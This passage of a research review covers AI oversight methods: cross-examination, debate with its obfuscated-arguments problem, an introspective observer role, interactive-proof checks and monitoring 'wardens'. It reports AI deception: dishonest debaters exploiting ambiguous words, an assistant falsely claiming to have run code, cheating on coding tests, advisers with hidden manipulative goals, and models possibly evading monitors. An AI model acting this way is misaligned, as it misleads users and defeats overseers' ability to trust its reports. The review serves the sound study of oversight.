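Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one other false answer. The researchers suggest that the examinee may have a consistent set of false beliefs, which would leave the examiner with no contradiction to find.

One of their examples suggests another explanation. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, it said that the shape had eight triangular faces, 12 edges and eight vertices, and the examiner accepted the claim. But these replies contradict each other, because in any convex solid with flat faces, the vertices minus the edges plus the faces equal 2, and ChatGPT's numbers give 4. A judge who knew this rule could have rejected the claim without knowing anything about octahedra.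 Noticing a contradiction can be easier than knowing the answer, but it may still take knowledge that a weak judge lacks.

Writing useful questions is also hard. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had newer language models question the explanations that an older model, Flan-UL2, gave for its answers. Their program breaks an explanation into short statements, looks for pairs that might conflict, and turns each pair into a yes-or-no question. It also records the reply a consistent speaker would give.

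In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items but then picks the Sikh guest. The program asks whether donating items implies giving them. If the model says yes, it has to explain why it picked the other guest.

In the best version of the program, 45% of the questions could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected reply, according to at least two of three human raters. When Llama-3 wrote the questions without the program's help, 38% met both criteria. The test used only 20 starting questions, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The raters judged only the questions, so the study doesn't show how many false answers those questions would have exposed. Villa and colleagues also warn that a consistent explanation can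 still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### Questioning a copy that has not heard the later argument

In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the examinee can see its claim and its earlier replies, which helps it stay consistent. A rule that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 removes this advantage. They had run debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by exploiting ambiguous words.

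Suppose a debater claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. There are really four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the opponent challenges the first group, the debater says "between" includes the endpoints, so the group is 2, 3 and 5. The same definition makes the second group 5 and 7. If the opponent then objects that 5 appears twice, the debater can say the groups were never meant to overlap. Each reply sounds reasonable to a judge who sees only one part of the argument.

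Under the cross-examination rule, the system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of later attacks on the argument, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids them. If it says that both groups include 5, the opponent attacks the addition. If it says that only the first group does, the opponent attacks the claim that the second contains two primes. If different copies give different definitions, the opponent can quote them to the judge.

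Researchers can copy a language model exactly, so the rule suits models better than people. A lone judge can use a similar method. Some participants in the 2022 experiment reset the model between questions and compared its replies, but they had no opponent to tell them which words to ask about.

The rule also has theoretical support. In a mathematical model where the judge is fast and the debaters have unlimited computing power, it expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. If the debaters' computing power is limited, the guarantee covers only conclusions that someone could verify with the same computing resources.

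### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

This limit mattered in the human debates too. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by stating that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these two statements must be false, but to identify which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and almost every small range that the judge checks will contain no factor.

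Cross-examination fails because the dishonest debater, like its opponent, doesn't know where the mistake is. A copy of the debater can defend every step the same way each time, so the opponent has no inconsistency to show the judge. Random checks are little better. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten has a 1% chance of finding it.

The judge can't reject every long argument, since an honest debater may need one too, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that it contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because the judge could learn that finding factors is unusually hard. But they believed they could build less obvious arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They conclude that an argument deserves trust only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough to remain correct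 unless many steps are wrong.

More recent debate theory uses the term cross-examination more narrowly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which one model works through a computation, stating the probability of each next result, and a second model can stop it at any step. The judge then decides only whether that step is right. This greatly reduces the judge's work, but the protocol depends on the second model recognising the faulty step, which the debaters in 2020 often could not do.

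### Asking a different part of the model

A model can also repeat a false statement about its own actions. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an assistant falsely claimed to have run code. When the user asked about it directly, the assistant repeated the claim. Its answers were consistent, so a judge looking for contradictions would have found none.

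To solve this, the researchers trained a second role, the observer, in the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant and has access to the same internal computations. Training rewards the observer only for accuracy about the assistant's behaviour, and the assistant doesn't have access to the questions put to the observer. In the example, the observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run the code.

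In the first stage of training, the observer learned from two kinds of examples. In one, it read a user's message and answered questions about how the assistant would respond, and the researchers checked its answers against five actual responses. In the other, the researchers gave the assistant an instruction that the observer couldn't see, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the assistant's response. In the second stage, reinforcement learning taught the observer to reason about harder questions, such as how changing the user's message would change the assistant's behaviour. Throughout both stages, additional training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

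The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect five kinds of behaviour it had not been trained to detect: agreeing with users to please them, changing answers under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, falsely claiming to have run code or to be human, and letting irrelevant stakes influence estimates. They measured each method by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case of the behaviour higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

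| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| A model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

Access to the assistant's computations seems to help the observer, because two larger outside models that received the observer's training examples scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But the observer gained most on the tests of agreeing with users and of irrelevant stakes. On the two tests of lying, it did about as well as the best alternative or slightly worse.

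Training the observer also raised the score for directly questioning the assistant, from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers can't tell whether the assistant had learned to report on itself more accurately or whether its behaviour had become easier to recognise.

The researchers themselves looked for contradictions between copies of the assistant to decide which answers were lies. In one case, the assistant chose the same answer to a chemistry question in 12 of 15 neutral conversations, but chose a different answer in four of five conversations where the user claimed to be designing a weapon. Questioning fresh copies in different circumstances can expose a lie that the model would maintain within a single conversation. But the overseer has to guess what prompts the lie, and this method wouldn't catch a model that lies in every context.

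The evidence comes from one model, and the cheating test had only 40 cases. The researchers did not test a model trained to hide its aims. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. Since the observer reports only on the assistant, it may help a weak judge see that a consultant doesn't believe its own answer, but not that a sincere answer is wrong.

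### When consistency is evidence of truth

Consistent answers support a claim only if false claims are less likely than true ones to pass the same questioning. In the notation used for ChatGPT's examinations, $t/f$ has to be well above 1. If 97% of true claims and 95% of a skilled liar's false claims pass, passing raises the odds that a claim is true by only about 2%, however many questions the judge asked.

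Honest models can also repeat their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts at the same question. A method that checks whether answers vary had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that changed between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors. The low scores are largely true by definition, since the researchers selected those errors for being consistent. More worryingly, errors that changed between attempts became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that asking again cannot expose.

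Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, likewise conclude that tools for detecting false output detect inconsistency rather than falsehood. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of a claim. Questions about what the claim implies are better, because a model that always gets one fact wrong may still get related facts right, as ChatGPT did with the faces and edges of the octahedron.

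A second model can provide evidence that further questioning of the first can't. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time on some questions, and the larger Llama 3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that existing methods already come close to the best that one model's self-consistency can achieve, and that adding a second model's answers improves on that limit.

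A model doesn't always have to be stronger than the one it checks. On MMLU exam questions, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from another family was as good a check as a much more capable one, but on TriviaQA, stronger checkers did better. So a weak judge's disagreement with a consultant can be informative, as long as the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

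A judge who treats every contradiction as proof of falsehood will also reject some true claims, because an honest consultant may get a side question wrong. In the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read, the examinee had given a wrong reply in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim. The judge should therefore check whether the claim depends on the wrong reply.

A judge rarely knows how often a particular consultant's false claims would pass. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting an answer only if it passes checks that set a limit in advance on the chance of a false claim getting through.

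## Can questioning be designed so that only checked evidence counts?

An interactive proof is a conversation that lets a weak verifier check a much stronger prover's claims without trusting the prover, because each question has a known chance of catching a false claim. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that are identical except perhaps in colour, and a model with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the model can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, it can only guess, so a false claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds.

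Since 1985, computer scientists have studied conversations in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. They call a protocol sound if the verifier is very unlikely to accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. They call it complete if an honest prover can almost always get the verifier to accept a true claim. A useful protocol needs both properties, since a verifier could achieve soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or completeness alone by accepting every claim.

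In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier questioning a single prover can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that plain debate can settle. So in theory, questioning one model well can be as useful as having two debate. But the proof assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, a precisely defined problem and a verifier that never makes a mistake. In ordinary consultancy, a judge can ask for the text around a quote, but nobody knows in advance how often a consultant defending a wrong answer would still convince the judge.

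### Giving credit only for passed checks

Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes while checking its replies. The claim stays fixed during a review, and if the model revises its answer, a new review begins. Before starting, the judge sets a limit on the number of rounds and a limit $\delta$, such as 5%, on the chance of accepting a false claim.

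In each round, the judge asks a question, the model replies, and the judge runs a check. If a check fails, the judge rejects the claim at once. The judge also rejects it if the rounds run out before enough evidence has built up, so a rejection doesn't mean the claim is false.

How much a passed check counts depends on two numbers. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the judge carries it out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest chance that the judge does so. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the judge gets wrong. Its chance of passing is therefore at most

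$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

The judge starts with a score of 1 and divides it by $\bar{q}$ after each pass. The judge accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If a false claim passes half the time and the judge makes no errors, each pass doubles the score. It goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the judge accepts after five passes.

This rule works because a false claim can't raise the average score. In the example, a false claim's score doubles at most half the time and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never exceeds 1. False claims can therefore reach a score of 20 in at most one review in 20, since a higher rate would push the average above 1. This limit holds however the model adapts its replies, even if the model is dishonest.

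The probability that the claim is true depends on how often the model is right, not only on the score. Suppose only one in ten of a model's claims is true, and the judge accepts 91% of true claims and 5% of false ones. About a third of the claims the judge accepts will be false.

For true claims, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit. Let $a$ be the lowest chance that an honest model gives a truthful reply with everything the judge needs. If the score can reach the threshold within $K$ rounds, the judge accepts a true claim with a probability of at least

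$$\prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m$$

Extra rounds therefore make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each one also gives the model or the judge another chance to spoil the review of a true claim.

A clarifying question, such as a request to explain a term, earns no credit. A false claim may survive the reply every time, so $q$ is 1 and the score stays the same. The question still uses a round, though the reply may help the judge decide what to check next. A question meant to expose a contradiction earns credit only if someone can show how often a false claim would fail it. In ordinary consultancy, by contrast, a fluent explanation can raise the judge's confidence by itself.

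The judge can still follow up suspicions if it uses a random check with a fixed probability in each round and otherwise asks whatever the conversation suggests. The model sees the question but not how the judge chose it. The score gives credit only for the random part, so if random checks make up a fifth of the questions, each pass counts for about a fifth as much evidence as it would if every question were a random check.

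### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a model claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, the matrices $A$ and $B$, gives a third matrix $C$. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check this in 1977. After the model has committed to $C$, the judge draws a random column of zeros and ones, $t$, and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. If the product is right, the two always match. Here is a small example with one mistake:

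$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The 9 should be an 8. If $t$ is (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10) and the false product passes. If $t$ is (0, 1), they give (4, 8) and (4, 9), so the false product fails. The wrong number is in the second column, so the judge catches the error whenever the second entry of $t$ is 1, which happens half the time.

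The check is at least this strong however many entries are wrong. If every number in $t$ is fixed except the one that multiplies a particular wrong entry, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. A false product therefore passes one check at most half the time, and passes all five at most about 3.1% of the time. If a true product passes each check 99% of the time, the judge accepts it with probability $0.99^5$, or 95.1%.

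Zhang and colleagues also allow for the judge's own mistakes, with the model and the judge each succeeding about 99% of the time. They wanted a false product to be accepted at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. For a 20-by-20 product, five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee at least 91.1% acceptance of a true product. Only five checks meet both targets, because four could accept too many false products and six could reject too many true ones.

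The researchers compare this with a judge who spends the same effort multiplying the matrices in full. That judge's limit on false acceptance is 6.2%, which misses the target, although the guarantee for true products is slightly better at 93.8%. The comparison depends on a guessed figure for how mentally demanding the full multiplication is. When they halve that figure, full multiplication meets both targets too, at 3.4% and 96.6%. Nobody measured how reliably people do either task.

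Checking saves more arithmetic when the matrices are large. For the 20-by-20 case, five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications instead of 15,600. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, they take about 30 million instead of 2 billion.

### Checking a timetable

Suppose a model has written a conference timetable and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists 20 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and one of them fails. Each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the failure. The chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would take about a third of the work and certainly find the failure.

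The organiser could avoid drawing the same requirement twice, but even 19 different checks leave a 5% chance of missing the one that fails. The problem is that the error shows up in only one place:

| What the judge checks | Chance of catching a single error | Random checks needed to get below 5% | Checks needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, by Freivalds' method | 1 in 2 | 5 | – |
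| Timetable with 20 requirements | 1 in 20 | 59 | 20 |
| Timetable with 100 requirements | 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 |
| 20-by-20 matrix product, one entry at a time | 1 in 400 | 1,197 | 400 |

The first and last rows concern the same kind of claim. Checking single entries has almost no chance of finding a mistake, but Freivalds' method combines the entries so that one mistake affects half of the possible questions. The benefit therefore comes from the design of the check, not from having a model to talk to.

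Zhang and colleagues analyse a timetable with 100 requirements. Their organiser has time for 20 rounds and carries out 90% of checks correctly. Even if every question is a random check, the organiser needs 332 passes. If only one question in five is random, the number rises to 1,663. Over that many rounds, the organiser's errors reduce the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct timetable almost to zero.

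### Which claims suit this kind of questioning

Random questioning works best when any error would affect many of the possible answers. If half of the 20 requirements failed, five random checks would very likely find a failure. The hidden flaws that Barnes and Christiano describe are harder to catch this way, because a single bad step in a long argument is as hard to find as a single conflict in a long timetable. An exact checker, such as a proof assistant (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof), can also solve the problem.

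The claim must also be definitely true or false, and the judge must be able to carry out the checks. Zhang and colleagues exclude matters of preference, creative work, contested judgments, questions for which the evidence is unavailable, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Even a formal guarantee covers only the claim as the judge wrote it, so a timetable can meet every listed requirement and still be bad because the organiser forgot one.

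The hidden stories in the reading experiments are poorly suited to checking by sampling. In the session on *The Cool War*, the judge reasonably tried to sample the story by asking for its first and last 500 characters. But a story of 30,000 characters has 60 passages of that length, and if only one contains the decisive fact, a random request has a 1 in 60 chance of finding it. The judge would then have to recognise the fact's importance. To cover the story reliably, the judge would have to read nearly all of it.

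In both worked cases, the judge doesn't need the conversation. Anyone with the three matrices can run Freivalds' check on them, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the organiser already has the timetable and the records. The colour-blind judge's test, however, does need the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether conversation helps in practice by comparing people who check a whole claim at once, people who check small pieces from a fixed file, and people who request those pieces from a model. Comparing the last two groups would come close to measuring how much asking helps.

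People may also be worse at small checks than the examples require. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### What happened when language models did the questioning

The simulations by Zhang and colleagues don't test these guarantees. A language model plays the judge and challenges whatever part of the argument looks weakest. The judge has no fixed list of checks, keeps no running score, and can accept the answer without asking anything.

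They used 198 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a still harder test. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the judge accepted it and the model never changed it. As with the cross-examinations of ChatGPT, dividing the acceptance rate for right answers by the rate for wrong ones gives the factor by which acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right.

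| Questions | Model and judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 38% (3 of 8) | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

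Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right on GPQA, but not on the harder test. There, only 15% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 22% of those it didn't accept, although this difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku couldn't check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. An overseer without an answer key could not have known that Haiku's acceptance was no longer good evidence.

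The stronger pair did better on the same test, but both the model and the judge had changed, so we can't tell which change was responsible. On GPQA, the judges also failed to accept between a third and nearly half of the answers that were right from the start.

In two further tests on GPQA, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku did not know this and could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 sessions. When the instructions also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

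Haiku therefore accepted 6% to 9% of deliberate falsehoods, compared with 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. This doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch, because Sonnet's honest mistakes were on questions it found hard, while the deliberate ones covered the whole test, including questions that Haiku may have been able to answer alone. Zhang and colleagues don't report how Haiku did without the conversation, so we can't tell how much its questions helped. In earlier experiments, some judges summarised a critic's claims instead of checking them, and a judge can do the same with a consultant's replies.

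### When silence counts as evidence

The organiser's list also tells the judge which records must exist, so if the model fails to produce one, the check fails. Economists have used persuasion games to study when a listener can hold silence against a speaker. In these games, as *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes them, sellers try to influence buyers with verifiable information. The rules resemble consultancy with verified quotes, since the speaker can omit evidence but can't forge it.

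Suppose a seller knows that a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will prove it. Buyers can then infer that silence means 4 or less, which gives a seller with a 4 a reason to prove it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then 2, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from proof. A sceptical buyer can therefore assume that any seller who says nothing has a 1.

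In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) find that competition between interested parties may not be needed to bring out all the relevant facts if the listener thinks strategically and is well informed about both the subject and what the speakers want. Otherwise, even competition is not generally enough, although speakers with strongly opposed interests can reduce the listener's need for such knowledge. This favors debate over consultancy when the judge is weak, because a weak judge usually lacks the knowledge that would make one speaker enough.

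Silence is much harder to interpret when the judge doesn't know what evidence exists. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) analyses a speaker whose tests only sometimes produce evidence. A speaker with unfavourable results can gain by pretending to have no evidence, because the listener has to give silent speakers some benefit of the doubt.

Suppose half of all consultants defend the right answer, and 60% of those can find a decisive quote, while consultants with wrong answers never can. A consultant who doesn't offer a decisive quote is then right 29% of the time. If only 10% of honest consultants could find one, the figure would be 47%, so close to the initial 50% that the judge could infer almost nothing from the missing quote. Both situations occurred in the 2023 experiments. In the *Muck Man* session, the position numbers on the quotes proved that a missing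 clause existed, so the judge could reasonably treat the consultant's evasion as evidence against its answer. In another session, GPT-4 correctly argued that a story never gives a murderer's motive, and the judge took GPT-4's lack of evidence as a sign of deceit.

People can be too trusting when a speaker stays silent, even if they know exactly what the speaker could reveal. Jin, Luca and Martin had 324 people play the game with numbers from 1 to 5 for 45 rounds in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). Speakers earned more when listeners guessed high, and listeners earned more when they guessed accurately. About 95% of speakers with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. They earned more by keeping quiet because listeners overestimated the hidden numbers.

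Listeners learned to assume the worst only in the version where everyone saw the true number after each round. Telling participants how often speakers revealed each number was not enough. An overseer who rarely finds out whether the consultant was right would have little chance to learn to do the same.

### A third model that warns the judge

A judge who doesn't know what to look for might get help from another model. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the person an AI may be manipulating. The warden can't block messages or see the other model's hidden reasoning, and the person can ignore its warnings.

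In the study, 120 participants each made four decisions after talking with an AI. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy to present to a board, and decided how much access a coding assistant should have to their files. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. Gemini 3 Flash played the adviser, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash played the warden.

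People made the choice that the manipulative AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. In the hiring task it was 19 points, which was not statistically significant. The study had no group that decided without an AI, so the 65.4% includes people who would have made that choice anyway.

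The warden also interfered with honest advice. Among people who talked with an honest AI, it reduced the share who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it often misclassified fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest adviser's focus on the best average return as suspicious. The effect on file access was less clearly harmful, because people usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading only the files the assistant needed.

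Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If every wrong decision costs the same, a warden prevents more errors than it causes only when the share $m$ of manipulative advisers satisfies

$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1-m)$$

This works out at about 20%. If fewer than one adviser in five is manipulative, people would make more mistakes with the warden than without it. The warden could still be worth having if the mistakes it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

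Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 conversations between language models across 14 scenarios. The warden cut the manipulative model's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also cut honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. At these rates, the warden prevents more manipulative successes than honest ones only if more than about 40% of advisers are manipulative.

The warden did not have to be as capable as the manipulator. A warden no stronger than the model it protected reduced manipulation to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for one as strong as the manipulator. However, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so the simulations may exaggerate how well a weak warden would protect a person.

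In the simulations, manipulation succeeded 23 points less often when the warden explained the danger than when it could send only a fixed alert. Several wardens also protected their targets better than an instruction to be sceptical did. An explanation can give the judge something to check. In one session, the warden pointed out that a website project did not require access to the user's entire home directory. The user could assess this claim without knowing whether the assistant was honest.

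A warning from the warden is still not checked evidence in the sense of an interactive proof, because nobody knows how likely the warden is to miss a manipulative argument. The warden is instructed to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt, growing pressure and suspicious claims. A consultant who calmly selects true but misleading quotes would show few of these signs, and the researchers did not train the manipulative model to evade the warden. It might be safer to let the warden suggest what to check but count only passed checks towards acceptance. Neither Wachowiak and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested that combination.
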